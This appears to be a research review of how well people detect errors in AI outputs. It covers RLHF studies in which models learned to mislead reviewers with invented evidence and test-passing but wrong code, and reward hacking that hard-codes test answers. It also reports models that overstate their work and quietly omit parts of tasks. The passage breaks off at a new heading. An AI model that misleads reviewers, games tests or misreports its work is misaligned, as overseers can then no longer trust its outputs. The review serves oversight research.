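Training on human approval may make an AI's wrong answers more convincing without making its answers better. In the best-known experiment, the share of wrong answers that reviewers approved rose by 18 to 24 percentage points after this training. Critics have since found serious problems with how the researchers trained the AI, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect can happen than of how large it usually is.

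### How approval can rise without correctness

RLHF discourages only the errors that raters notice, and it can encourage errors that help an answer look right. OpenAI warned of this in an early post about AI critics.

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, of which 50 are right. Raters approve all the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. They reject the other 30, which contain obvious errors. The table shows two ways training could get rid of the rejected answers.

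| | Right | Wrong but approved | Wrong and rejected | Flawed among the approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 20 | 30 | 29% |
| Training replaces rejected answers with more of the kinds that raters approved | 71 | 29 | 0 | 29% |
| Training makes the obvious errors convincing | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% |

Either way, raters end up approving everything, and their detection rate falls from 60% to zero. If training replaces the rejected answers, the AI becomes more accurate, and someone who uses only approved answers is no worse off than before. Review no longer catches errors because training has already removed every error the raters would have caught. If training instead makes obvious errors convincing, the AI is no more accurate, and its approved answers are much less reliable.

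In practice, training on human approval probably makes an AI somewhat more accurate and its remaining errors somewhat harder to see. Experimenters therefore need to measure how often the AI is correct separately from how often people approve flawed work.

### The experiment with reading questions and programs

Wen and colleagues measured both. They began with two small open models, one for questions about long passages and one for programming problems, and trained them further with one of three reward signals:

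- For the reading questions, they used a task-specific reward model that imitated people's judgements of answers and supporting arguments in an earlier experiment on AI debate.
- In a separate run on the same questions, they used a general reward model that imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two AI replies and pick the better one.
- For the programs, they gave a reward whenever the code passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

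The researchers used the rule for programs because they didn't have enough human ratings. Reviewers in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so passing two easy tests seemed a reasonable substitute for their approval. The rule's verdicts later correlated with reviewers' verdicts almost as well as reviewers' verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 compared with 0.63). Whether a program was actually correct correlated less well with reviewers' verdicts (0.49).

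Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, then judged the AI's answers to reading questions. They had three minutes for each question and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Wen and colleagues had started with 45 readers and 20 programmers but dropped the weakest after a trial round, including readers who agreed blindly with the AI. Reviewers didn't know whether an output came from before or after training, and nobody judged the same question twice.

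| Task and reward signal | False approval rate, before → after | All wrong verdicts, before → after | Change in approval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 |
| Reading, general | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 |

The AI's correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The false approval rates cover only questions that the AI got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the increase. Reviewers also tried as hard as before. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

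After the AI was trained with the task-specific reward model, reviewers judged its answers less accurately than a coin toss would have. Greater leniency is unlikely to explain this. The AI answered roughly half of the reading questions correctly. Assuming an even split, the figures imply that reviewers rejected about 45% of right answers before training and 52% afterwards, when they were more likely to approve a wrong answer than a right one.

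The trained reading model supported its wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence, such as statistics that led one reviewer to agree confidently. Its arguments were also more consistent than the earlier model's, which sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, a flaw reviewers easily noticed. Reviewers were probably able to recognise most of the trained model's errors but overlooked them, since the passages were ordinary prose and people without a time limit had agreed on the right answers.

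The programs changed in a similar way. For one problem, the earlier model wrote code that passed 58% of the full set of tests but failed the first test a reviewer tried. The mistake was easy to find because the main check was in a separate function. The trained model's code passed every test that reviewers wrote but only 27% of the full set, and its tangled loops made it hard to follow. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that reviewers looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

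To check whether the original reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for outputs that were actually correct. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less than in the main experiment. The reading model's explanations were often unconvincing, so people tended to say they were unsure. This suggests that the original reward signals, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the errors more persuasive.

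### Problems with the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage and scored each answer using only the question, the two options and the AI's argument. An argument with an invented quotation could therefore score as high as one with a genuine quotation. In the earlier debate experiment that supplied the human judgements, a tool had shown judges which quotations were real.

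The AI being trained received only the first 482 tokens of the passage, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether these shortened passages contained enough information to answer the question, and in 86–88% of cases it rated them insufficient. The AI usually had to guess, and could raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively for its guess. In a rerun with the original setup, the trained AI chose the same option about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

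The programming task had milder versions of these problems. The training software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the AI's programs to 384 tokens. A tight limit may encourage dense code, which could partly explain why the programs became harder to read. Chandna and colleagues doubted that this accounted for most of the programming result but didn't test it.

They then fixed the reading experiment that used the general reward model. They supplied the full passages, switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model that could handle them, and had the AI reason before it answered instead of afterwards. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, training raised the AI's accuracy to about 70%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

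When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the AI needed the full text to learn the task. In the original, the reward had risen while accuracy fell, but this didn't happen again even with the short passages. The newer model or the new instructions must have made the difference, and they didn't find out which.

The repair covers only one of the three setups, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. An AI that answers 70% of questions correctly still gets 30% wrong, and nobody measured how convincing those wrong answers were. The table of 100 answers shows that accuracy can rise while the detection rate falls. Chandna and colleagues' results show that approval training can change correctness, but they don't show that reviewers would catch the remaining errors.

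Wen's team replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They said they withheld the passage to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document, and that shortened inputs are common in popular training software. They also said they had never instructed the AI to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper didn't mention these choices. A table in the paper's appendix lists the reward model's inputs, and the passage isn't among them, but a reader could easily miss what that implies.

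### How much of the result survives

Reviewers who had the passage, or could run the program, approved many more wrong outputs after the AI was trained than before, and no later study has contradicted this. The AI learned to satisfy reward models, which are crude automatic judges, and the same tricks worked on screened reviewers who had more information.

However, the figures are a poor estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. A company that trains an AI to answer questions about documents would normally make sure that both the AI and the reward model could read them. When both can, telling the truth is often the easiest way to earn a high score. Wen's description of the setup as standard is therefore hard to defend for the reading task, but easier to defend for the programming task.

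The reward models didn't have the passage, which makes the experiment more relevant to work that raters can't check. A rater who lacks the knowledge to judge an argument is in much the same position, and this could be true of every rater judging a superhuman plan. The repaired experiment is a better guide to tasks where raters have what they need to judge the work. Most real tasks fall between these extremes, so the size of the effect probably depends on how much raters can check.

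A second human study, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), supports this. It used an AI shop assistant that knew the features of three products, while customers had to ask about them. The researchers trained one version on ratings that a simulated customer gave straight after the conversation, and another on ratings that the simulated customer gave after learning how the purchase turned out. Two hundred people then shopped with one version or the other.

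| Version | Rating straight after the conversation | Rating after the outcome | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on immediate ratings | 3.74 out of 5 | 2.65 out of 5 | 64% |
| Trained on ratings given after the outcome | 3.69 out of 5 | 3.71 out of 5 | 23% |

Right after the conversation, people rated the two versions almost equally. They couldn't tell which one had exaggerated, for instance by claiming a television had a resolution it lacked. The study had no group that used the assistant before this extra training, so it doesn't show how much worse training on immediate ratings had made it. In the simulations, though, customers' satisfaction rose steadily as their purchases got worse.

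Liang and colleagues also found a partial remedy, which was to have raters judge simulated consequences instead of the AI's account of them. This works if the simulation is reasonably accurate, or at least if the AI's answer can't influence the simulation's mistakes. That is plausible for televisions, but simulating the consequences of a complicated plan may be as hard as evaluating the plan. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, multi-stage processes would need something more elaborate.

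### What happens when developers reward only correct answers

When a program can check a task's answers, developers can reward correctness without human approval. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects people's ability to check a model's work. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems, rewarding it only when its final answer was right.

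OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes a model whose solutions became harder to judge as training made it much better at mathematics. The solutions grew longer, since the model often solved the same problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. The researchers gave 75 people 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. People became slower and less accurate as training went on, especially on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve. They made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions.

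This doesn't necessarily contradict Wen's finding that a reward for correctness did little to increase false approvals, because Kirchner's figures combine false approvals with false alarms, and a confused reviewer may make either mistake. In both experiments, explanations got worse when the reward didn't depend on them. Wen's reviewers responded by saying they were unsure, which is much safer than approving a wrong answer with confidence. Kirchner's 45-second time limit may also have exaggerated the effect, because that isn't long to read a solution that goes through the problem several times.

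Kirchner and colleagues then tried to preserve readability by training the model to write solutions that a much weaker model could check. They call the strong model the prover and the weak one, which had about a thousandth of the computing power in its initial training, the verifier. A solution is checkable in their sense if it has two properties:

- Completeness: the prover's solution is correct, and the verifier accepts it.
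- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any prover of the same kind, including one that is trying to fool it.

In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, then trained the prover in two roles. They rewarded the helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The verifier trained on the sneaky solutions in the next round, so a trick that worked once usually stopped working.

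Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, the solutions were as easy to judge as they had been before training, and the prover was much better at mathematics. But it gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained purely for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

The method worked only when the verifier's ability fell within a certain range. With a verifier ten times smaller still, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. With a verifier as large as the prover, the verifier didn't become harder to fool, and the solutions were again hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that an equally capable prover could predict the verifier's mistakes too easily, but they hadn't tuned the settings for every size.

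Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was right, which is the setup closest to ordinary RLHF. In a pilot study with ten reviewers, people judged these solutions about as accurately in later rounds as in earlier ones, which is reassuring. The same pilot suggested that people found the later sneaky solutions harder to judge. Neither result is strong evidence, because Kirchner and colleagues warn that the pilot's design was flawed. The reviewers worked through the rounds in order over a month, so they may have improved with practice or grown tired.

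The legibility tax may be avoidable. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, trained one model to solve problems and a separate "translator" to rewrite its solutions so they were easier to check, without changing the answers. Accuracy was 56.9% with the translator, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for their version of Kirchner's method. The translated solutions became shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people judged them more accurately. A translation may also hide how the solver really reached its answer, although a reviewer who only needs to know whether the answer is right doesn't need to know this.

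Both methods need problems with known answers for training. Using them to teach an AI to write checkable plans would depend on habits learned on mathematics carrying over to plans, which neither study tested.

### Evidence from newer and deployed models

Developers now train many reasoning models on tasks that a program can grade. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that this sometimes makes a model's written reasoning a better guide to how it reached its answer, but only with suitable training data. Varied data and examples of following instructions helped. Improvements in reasoning ability didn't by themselves make models more transparent. The study concerns how well the reasoning reflects the model's internal processing, so it doesn't show whether people would catch more errors. Even reasoning that accurately reflects that processing may be hard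 to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reasoning can seem coherent at each step and still skip steps that only a strong model could fill in.

Automatic marking also selects for undetected errors, but different ones. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), AI agents often write code that contains the expected answers to the tests, or exploit weaknesses in the tests. Their code then passes without working correctly, much like the programs in Wen's experiment that satisfied two easy tests. A human reviewer who relies on the same tests will approve it.

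Training on human approval has caused trouble in at least one widely used product. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. The paper also describes research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people comparing AI replies tended to prefer those that matched their own beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. But GPT-4o's flattery was so blatant that users noticed it, so the case provides little evidence about errors that nobody notices.

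Ryan Greenblatt gives the most detailed account of subtler problems in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, written in April 2026 after months of difficult projects with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. Greenblatt found that these models often oversold their work and left out awkward parts of a task without saying so. In Greenblatt's view, AI outputs were getting better at seeming good faster than at being good, particularly on work that was hard to check.

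Greenblatt asked a model to build a set of questions that each required several steps of reasoning. The model put the answer to one of the steps in the question itself, then presented a neatly formatted sample without mentioning the mistake. When Greenblatt asked whether there were any issues, the model pointed it out at once. Reviewers might catch many easily recognised errors like this just by asking, as long as they remember to ask and the model answers honestly.

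Greenblatt blames how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training, but he infers this from experience, and no experiment has compared these models with versions trained differently. The projects were also unusually difficult and ran unsupervised for long periods, so most users probably see such problems less often. *Why do models task game* offers weak support for a common cause. Across many models, those that cheated more on agent tasks also more often made up plausible answers to impossible questions, such as questions about software that doesn't exist. When models misrepresented their work, their written reasoning often contained no plan to deceive.

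Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that developers would greatly reduce these problems within a year on comparable tasks. Companies have a commercial reason to fix faults that their customers notice. But Greenblatt thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on the tasks hardest to check, where experts often disagree and a quick look isn't enough.

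## Whether people find errors in long AI-written texts

People miss many errors in long AI-written texts, even on subjects they know well. In the two studies with the most useful counts, careful readers working without AI help missed about a quarter to a half of the flawed summaries or planted errors. But neither study varied the length of the texts while keeping the errors the same, so it's unclear how much of the difficulty comes from length.

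### Why length should make checking harder

A longer text usually contains more false claims, so readers have more chances to miss one. Suppose a reader has a 60% chance of catching each false claim. If a text contains ten and the chances are independent, the reader has only a 0.6% chance of catching them all.

A long text also draws on sources that the reader may not have read. The reader can confirm a claim by finding one passage that supports it, but may have to search the whole source to reject a claim that has no basis in it.

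Different kinds of error require different checks:

- An invented fact contradicts the source or has no basis in it. The reader has to compare the claim with the source.
- An unsupported citation points to a real document that doesn't back up the claim. The reader has to open the document and find the relevant part.
- An omission leaves out something important. The reader has to know what the text should have contained.
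- An internal contradiction consists of two passages that can't both be true. The reader doesn't need an outside source, but has to remember the first passage on reaching the second. A report with 200 claims contains 19,900 pairs of claims, so nobody can compare them all deliberately.

Nearly all the available detection rates are for invented facts.

### Why agreement between readers isn't enough

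In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that 73% included no human evaluation of such summaries. They then compared two ways of checking 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles. In one, judges gave each summary a single accuracy score. In the other, judges marked each clause as right or wrong, and the score was the share marked right.

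Judges agreed more when they marked individual clauses than when they scored whole summaries. The standard deviation between judges' scores fell from 18.5 points out of 100 to 6.8 for the stories, and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the articles. Some of this drop comes from averaging, because an average of many yes-or-no verdicts varies less than one overall impression even if each verdict is no more accurate. The scores for whole story summaries also came from an earlier study with its own judges.

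To measure accuracy, Krishna and colleagues changed a name or reversed the meaning of a clause in 50 summaries and left another 50 alone. Judges gave the right verdict 93% of the time. Since half the summaries were flawed, the judges must have detected at least 86% of the flawed ones. This is high, but people had written the original summaries, and each planted error was in a clause that the judges had to check. Highlighting the relevant passages of the story didn't improve accuracy, and nearly all the judges who answered a questionnaire said they needed to read the whole source.

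Errors that AI systems make naturally can be much harder to find, even in short texts. For *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) collected 96 AI-written summaries of amateur stories that averaged 767 words. They checked every summary in three ways, merged the results and removed false alarms, which left 60 flawed summaries and 36 sound ones.

| Method | Flawed summaries caught | Sound summaries rejected |
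|---|---|---|
| Three freelancers marked each sentence, and at least two had to reject the same one | 35 of 60 (58%) | 0 of 36 |
| Three of the researchers judged whole summaries and discussed them until they agreed | 43 of 60 (72%) | 0 of 36 |
| Three other freelancers judged whole summaries after reading possible errors suggested by GPT-4 | 50 of 60 (83%) | 15 of 36 (42%) |

The detection rates are upper limits, because the 60 flaws don't include any that all three methods missed. The zeros in the last column are true by definition, because Subbiah and colleagues accepted every error found by the first two methods.

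One error that only the third method caught was in a summary of a story about a goddess. The summary said that a man turned her down and called her a Karen, but in the story the man's husband called her that. Readers could easily understand this error once someone pointed it out, so the others had overlooked it rather than failed to understand it.

The freelancers who marked sentences agreed almost perfectly with one another, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Researchers often treat such labels as ground truth, but these labels missed 25 flawed summaries. The three researchers found more of the flaws, although all three initially agreed on only 46% of the summaries.

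If Subbiah and colleagues had used the freelancers' labels as ground truth, they would have counted as false alarms 19 real errors that the researchers found. The researchers' false alarm rate would then have been 31%. A study that uses people's labels as ground truth can therefore underestimate its best reviewers.

A capture–recapture estimate would have suggested that both groups had missed some flawed summaries. The freelancers found 35 and the researchers found 43, with 24 on both lists, which gives an estimated total of about 63. Together the two groups had found 54, leaving about nine, and the third method found six more. The true total may be higher than 63 if subtle errors were hard for everyone to find.

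The choice of readers also made a large difference. In a trial round, workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, approved 97% of the summaries, so they caught at most three of the 60 flawed ones.

### Readers who already knew the book

For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) avoided paying people to read long sources by hiring 14 people who had already read one or more of 26 recent books for pleasure. The researchers split five AI-written summaries of each book into claims, 3,158 in total. The readers could search the book's text when checking the claims and had to explain their verdicts.

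Kim and colleagues found that half of the false claims they analysed required indirect reasoning to refute, while the book directly contradicted only 37%. One summary said that a dead writer's mother confronts the woman who sold her daughter's manuscript. A reader has to know that no such scene occurs anywhere in the book to reject this claim.

These readers were better placed than almost any reviewer of an AI's work, but there is no way to tell from the study how many errors they missed, because their verdicts are the only ground truth. A second reader checked 115 of the claims and agreed with the first on 91%. But most of the claims were true, so high agreement was likely anyway, and the published kappa of 0.62 implies that the two readers would have agreed on about 77% by chance.

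### Experts checking research reports

AI research agents search the web, read many documents and write a report with citations. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested how well specialists check these reports. The specialists were PhD students who had published research on the subject. Each wrote six questions in their own area, received reports from three AI systems, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking.

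The specialists judged about 40 claims in each report. About a quarter of these were hidden tests with known answers, mostly genuine sentences that the researchers had altered to introduce an error. Some altered sentences cited the wrong source, some reversed cause and effect, and some dropped an important qualification. The specialists knew that some claims were tests and that they had to pass them to receive full pay.

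The specialists judged only 60.8% of the 143 test claims correctly, although they reported high confidence. Because 120 of the claims contained planted errors, someone who rejected everything would have scored 84%. Huang and colleagues don't give a separate detection rate, but the specialists must have caught between 64 of the 120 errors (53%), if they accepted all 23 sound claims, and 87 (73%), if they wrongly rejected all 23. The true figure is probably nearer the lower end, since experts are unlikely to have rejected every sound claim.

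This is the most relevant result for plan review, because the specialists had expertise, motivation and access to the wider literature. But the test used 15 reports, three per specialist, which implies only about five specialists. Huang and colleagues also don't give detection rates for different kinds of error, so readers can't tell whether wrong citations were easier to catch than faulty reasoning.

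The specialists' accuracy then rose to 90.9% as they reviewed verdicts and reasons from three increasingly capable AI checkers. With the first checker, they corrected many of their own mistakes, but none of the 16 that the checker had also made.

Adding human readers may help less than expected. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that people from a neighbouring speciality were slower and made more errors. As second readers, they often deferred to the first reader, which increased agreement without making the verdicts more accurate. Readers also lost concentration as they worked through long reports, though the researchers didn't measure the decline.

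### Whether readers open the citations

Citations make a report easier to check only if readers open them. In a US survey of 1,503 people, many said they check AI output (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). Studies that record people's behaviour are less encouraging.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students used ChatGPT's references the most, but even there the click rate was only about 12% and the hover rate about 22%. They may have already known some of the answers. Most of their satisfaction ratings were above 4 out of 5, including for systems with less accurate references.

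Real users of research tools behave similarly. In usage logs from Asta, an AI tool for scientists, the average click rate on links was 5.5% for reports that a language model rated as high quality and 3.8% for those it rated as low quality, according to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026). People probably clicked mostly on papers they wanted to read. If they had clicked mainly out of suspicion, the low-quality reports should have received more clicks.

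Readers who opened more citations would find some that don't support the claim. In a test reported in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations by OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those by Claude with web search. No study described here measures how many unsupported citations people catch, but they can't catch many by reading only the AI-written text.

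People can open another source and still miss an error. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool while searching for information with a chatbot. They often accepted a single agreeing source as proof, and some used the same chatbot to check its own answer.

### Omissions and contradictions

Checking a text claim by claim can't reveal what it leaves out. In separate comments on each summary, the readers in Kim and colleagues' study reported missing information in 52% of those by Claude 3 Opus, the best model in this respect, and 85% of those by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Depending on the model, between a third and two-thirds of the summaries left out key events.

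These figures show how often readers noticed an omission, but not what share of omissions they noticed. To measure that share, researchers would need to remove important material themselves and check whether readers noticed. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 planted errors and found that all of the systems struggled with omissions, so AI help may be weakest here too. The readers of the books could also draw on their own memory of the plot. A person reviewing an AI's plan may have nothing comparable, and a Planner could hide a risk by leaving it out.

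There is even less evidence on internal contradictions. Wen's reviewers easily noticed when a short argument contradicted itself, but we can infer little from that about whether people would notice a contradiction between passages 40 pages apart. When Krishna and colleagues planted errors, they edited the rest of each summary to keep it consistent, so their judges couldn't use contradictions to find the errors. Experimenters could easily test whether readers notice contradictions by changing a figure in one part of a long report and leaving it unchanged elsewhere.

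### Invented references that passed expert review

In 2025, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted at least 53 papers containing references to work that doesn't exist, though three to five experts had reviewed each paper. The company GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers with an automatic tool, and its staff checked the references that the tool flagged. They found 100 invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified 66 of these as complete fabrications.

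Some of the invented references should have been easy to spot, such as one that listed its authors as "John Smith and Jane Doe" and another that began with "Firstname Lastname". Others were more convincing, such as one with a working link to an unrelated paper. Most of the affected papers contained only one or two invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found the same pattern at other conferences and points out that reviewers can hardly find such references by hand outside their own expertise.

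Reviewers probably missed many of the fake references because they weren't looking for them. In a small survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly, and 24 said they had never suspected a fake one. Peer reviewers usually concentrate on a paper's methods and results, so these cases are a poor test of what the same experts could find if their job were to check references.

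Ansari mentions similar failures outside academia. The consultancy Deloitte refunded 98,000 Australian dollars for work that contained invented references, and the US government had to correct its "Make America Healthy Again" report because it also contained them.

None of these cases gives a detection rate. The NeurIPS scan covered only the accepted papers, out of 21,575 submissions. If reviewers rejected another 50 submissions because of invented references, the detection rate would be about 49%, but if they caught none, it would be zero. Some authors may also have added invented references after the review, and reviewers may have noticed others but not considered them serious enough to reject the paper.

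Larger audits show how common the problem is, but they have the same limitation. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao et al., 2026) estimates that scientific papers from 2025 contain at least 146,932 invented references, and that moderation and journal publication catch only a fraction of them. A program can easily check whether a cited document exists, but checking whether it supports the claim is harder.

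### What a full check costs

Suppose an AI agent writes a report containing 200 claims, and a reviewer spends two minutes checking each one. The review takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. If ten of the claims are false and the reviewer catches 60% of them, four false claims remain.

Two minutes may be far too little for difficult material. The table applies the pace of each study to the same 200 claims.

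| Basis for the estimate | Time per claim | Time for 200 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Median time for a clause in a story summary (Krishna and colleagues) | 41 seconds | 2.3 hours |
| The example | 2 minutes | 6.7 hours |
| Readers who knew the book, including time to write reasons and find quotations (Kim and colleagues) | about 5 minutes | 18 hours |
| First check of research reports, mostly by specialists (Huang and colleagues) | about 17 minutes | 56 hours |

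The last estimate is rough. It divides the time spent on the first round, two-thirds of the project's 400 or more hours, by 944 claims. The researchers also deliberately chose important and doubtful claims, so an average claim would take less time. But they found that a single hard claim could take hours.

A reviewer could save time by checking a random sample of 40 of the 200 claims, which takes 80 minutes at two minutes each. If ten claims are false, the sample has a 90% chance of including at least one, and a reviewer who catches 60% of the false claims they check has about a 72% chance of finding at least one. If only one claim is false, the sample has a 20% chance of including it, and the reviewer has a 12% chance of catching it.

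Checking a sample of a report is much better for judging its general quality than for finding one serious flaw. Krishna and colleagues found that summaries ranked in nearly the same order whether people checked half of the clauses or all of them, but warned that checking half might not work for summaries with very few errors.

Huang and colleagues chose claims for review more selectively, favouring those central to a report's conclusions and, among those, the ones an AI checker marked as doubtful. The reviewer then spends time on the claims most likely to matter, but is less likely to see a false claim that the checker misses.

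## Whether people find flaws in agents' plans and action records

People often trust flawed plans, even for ordinary errands such as changing money or booking a repair. In the experiment that measured this most directly, people distrusted flawed plans no more often than sound ones. They did far better on a puzzle with a few fixed rules, where they could work out on paper what every step would do.

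### How a plan differs from an answer

An answer is already right or wrong when a reviewer reads it. Whether a plan works also depends on who carries it out and what they run into, so the flaw may not be visible anywhere in the text. Experiments with agents have involved several kinds of flaw:

- A missing step. A plan for paying off a credit card left out looking up the full card number, although the customer had given only the last five digits.
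- An unstated assumption. An agent that compared ticket prices for an aquarium in Seattle assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, without asking.
- A step that the agent can't carry out as written. A plan for two currency trades put both of them in one main step, but the agent performed only one action per step, so it never made the second trade.
- A sound step that the agent carries out badly. A plan for a trip to Japan correctly included choosing an itinerary, but the agent usually chose one that didn't meet the traveller's requirements.

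A careful reader could notice the missing step in advance, and might find the assumption by asking what the agent was taking for granted. To see the problem with the currency plan, the reader would need to know how the agent works. No amount of reading would have shown that the agent would pick the wrong itinerary.

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) argue in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* that people tend to give an agent's plans the benefit of the doubt when nobody has specified exactly what the agent can do. For example, people may accept AI plans for things like weddings and menus because they sound plausible, even if nobody could carry them out.

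### Approving a plan beforehand

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people notice such flaws before an agent acts. The study gave 248 people an assistant based on GPT-3.5, a long-outdated OpenAI model. The assistant wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried it out in a simulation. Some people could edit the plans, some could correct the assistant's actions as it worked, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result.

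The 127 people who couldn't edit the plans all judged the same six, three of which the researchers had rated as flawed.

| Task | Flaw in the plan | People who distrusted it | Correct results when the agent worked alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Both trades in one step | 16% | 0% |
| Paying off a credit card | No step to find the card number | 16% | 78% |
| Booking a television repair | Unnecessary final step | 6% | 44% |
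| Changing an alarm | None | 5% | 95% |
| Booking return flights | None | 14% | 98% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | None | 19% | 6% |

On average, people distrusted 13% of the flawed plans and 13% of the sound ones. That gives a d′ of zero, the lowest of any experiment described so far. Some participants said the plans looked fine or they saw no room for improvement.

The result is weaker evidence against people's judgment than it seems. These people couldn't change the plans, so their answers had no effect on the outcome. The researchers' ratings also predicted outcomes poorly. The credit card plan usually worked despite its missing step, so people who trusted it were often right about the outcome, while the plan for Japan nearly always failed. If we count as bad the two plans that almost never produced a correct result, people distrusted the bad plans 17% of the time and the others 10% of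 the time, which is slightly better than guessing.

People who could edit the plans mostly failed to repair the currency plan, although a tutorial had explained that each main step should contain only one action. Only 10–13% ended up with both trades done. They also damaged sound plans. The agent set the alarm correctly 95% of the time when people left everything to it, but only 75% of the time when they could edit the plan. Editing a sound plan can do more harm than wrongly flagging it as flawed, because the agent then carries out the worse version.

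Asking reviewers questions about a plan seems to reduce their overreliance on it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks, some of which had missing, unnecessary or misordered steps. Before seeing the AI's draft, some people answered questions about what the plan assumed, others said how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third group did both. Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the work feel harder. Asking both kinds of question was no better and possibly worse. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so reviewers' preferences may be a poor guide to choosing a review procedure.

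Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, found that people are poor at telling which of two plans will help them more. People also choose among several proposals in Drexler's design, which should be easier than judging one plan alone if the optimists are right. The researchers had 126 people answer 300 multi-step questions with the help of AI-written plans, and collected 4,388 attempts to follow a plan and 5,584 comparisons between plans. People were about equally successful with the plans they preferred and the ones they didn't. They tended to prefer plans that were short and resembled the question, but neither feature predicted success. Many of the plans may have been about equally good, in which case choosing the worse one made little difference. The result is still a reason to be cautious about training planners on people's preferences.

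People did much better in a user study by Valmeekam and colleagues. Participants had to rearrange a few coloured blocks into a particular stack. They could move only uncovered blocks, and only onto the table or another uncovered block. Forty-eight participants received a suggested plan from GPT-4 and a warning that the AI could make mistakes. They earned an extra dollar for a working plan and lost 50 cents for a failed one. Only three accepted an incorrect suggestion, and two of those submitted it as their own plan.

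The study doesn't report a detection rate, but GPT-4 solved only about a third of these puzzles in the main experiment. If its suggestions to participants were wrong as often, about 32 of them were wrong, and people rejected roughly 90% of those. But people who received suggestions did no better than 49 people who worked without them.

These plans were easy to check because the rules were complete, the puzzles had only three to five blocks, and the researchers advised people to use pen and paper. Most people could also solve the puzzles themselves, as 39 of 50 did in a separate group without AI help. With complete rules, a human reviewer isn't necessary, since a program called VAL can check every step and identify the first one that breaks a rule. This supports davidad's approach of writing a formal model before evaluating plans, but somebody still has to get the model right. People can also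 do well without formal rules when the danger is obvious. In a study by Shi and colleagues, participants working without AI help correctly judged about 90% of the unsafe plans for a household robot.

### Checking while the agent works

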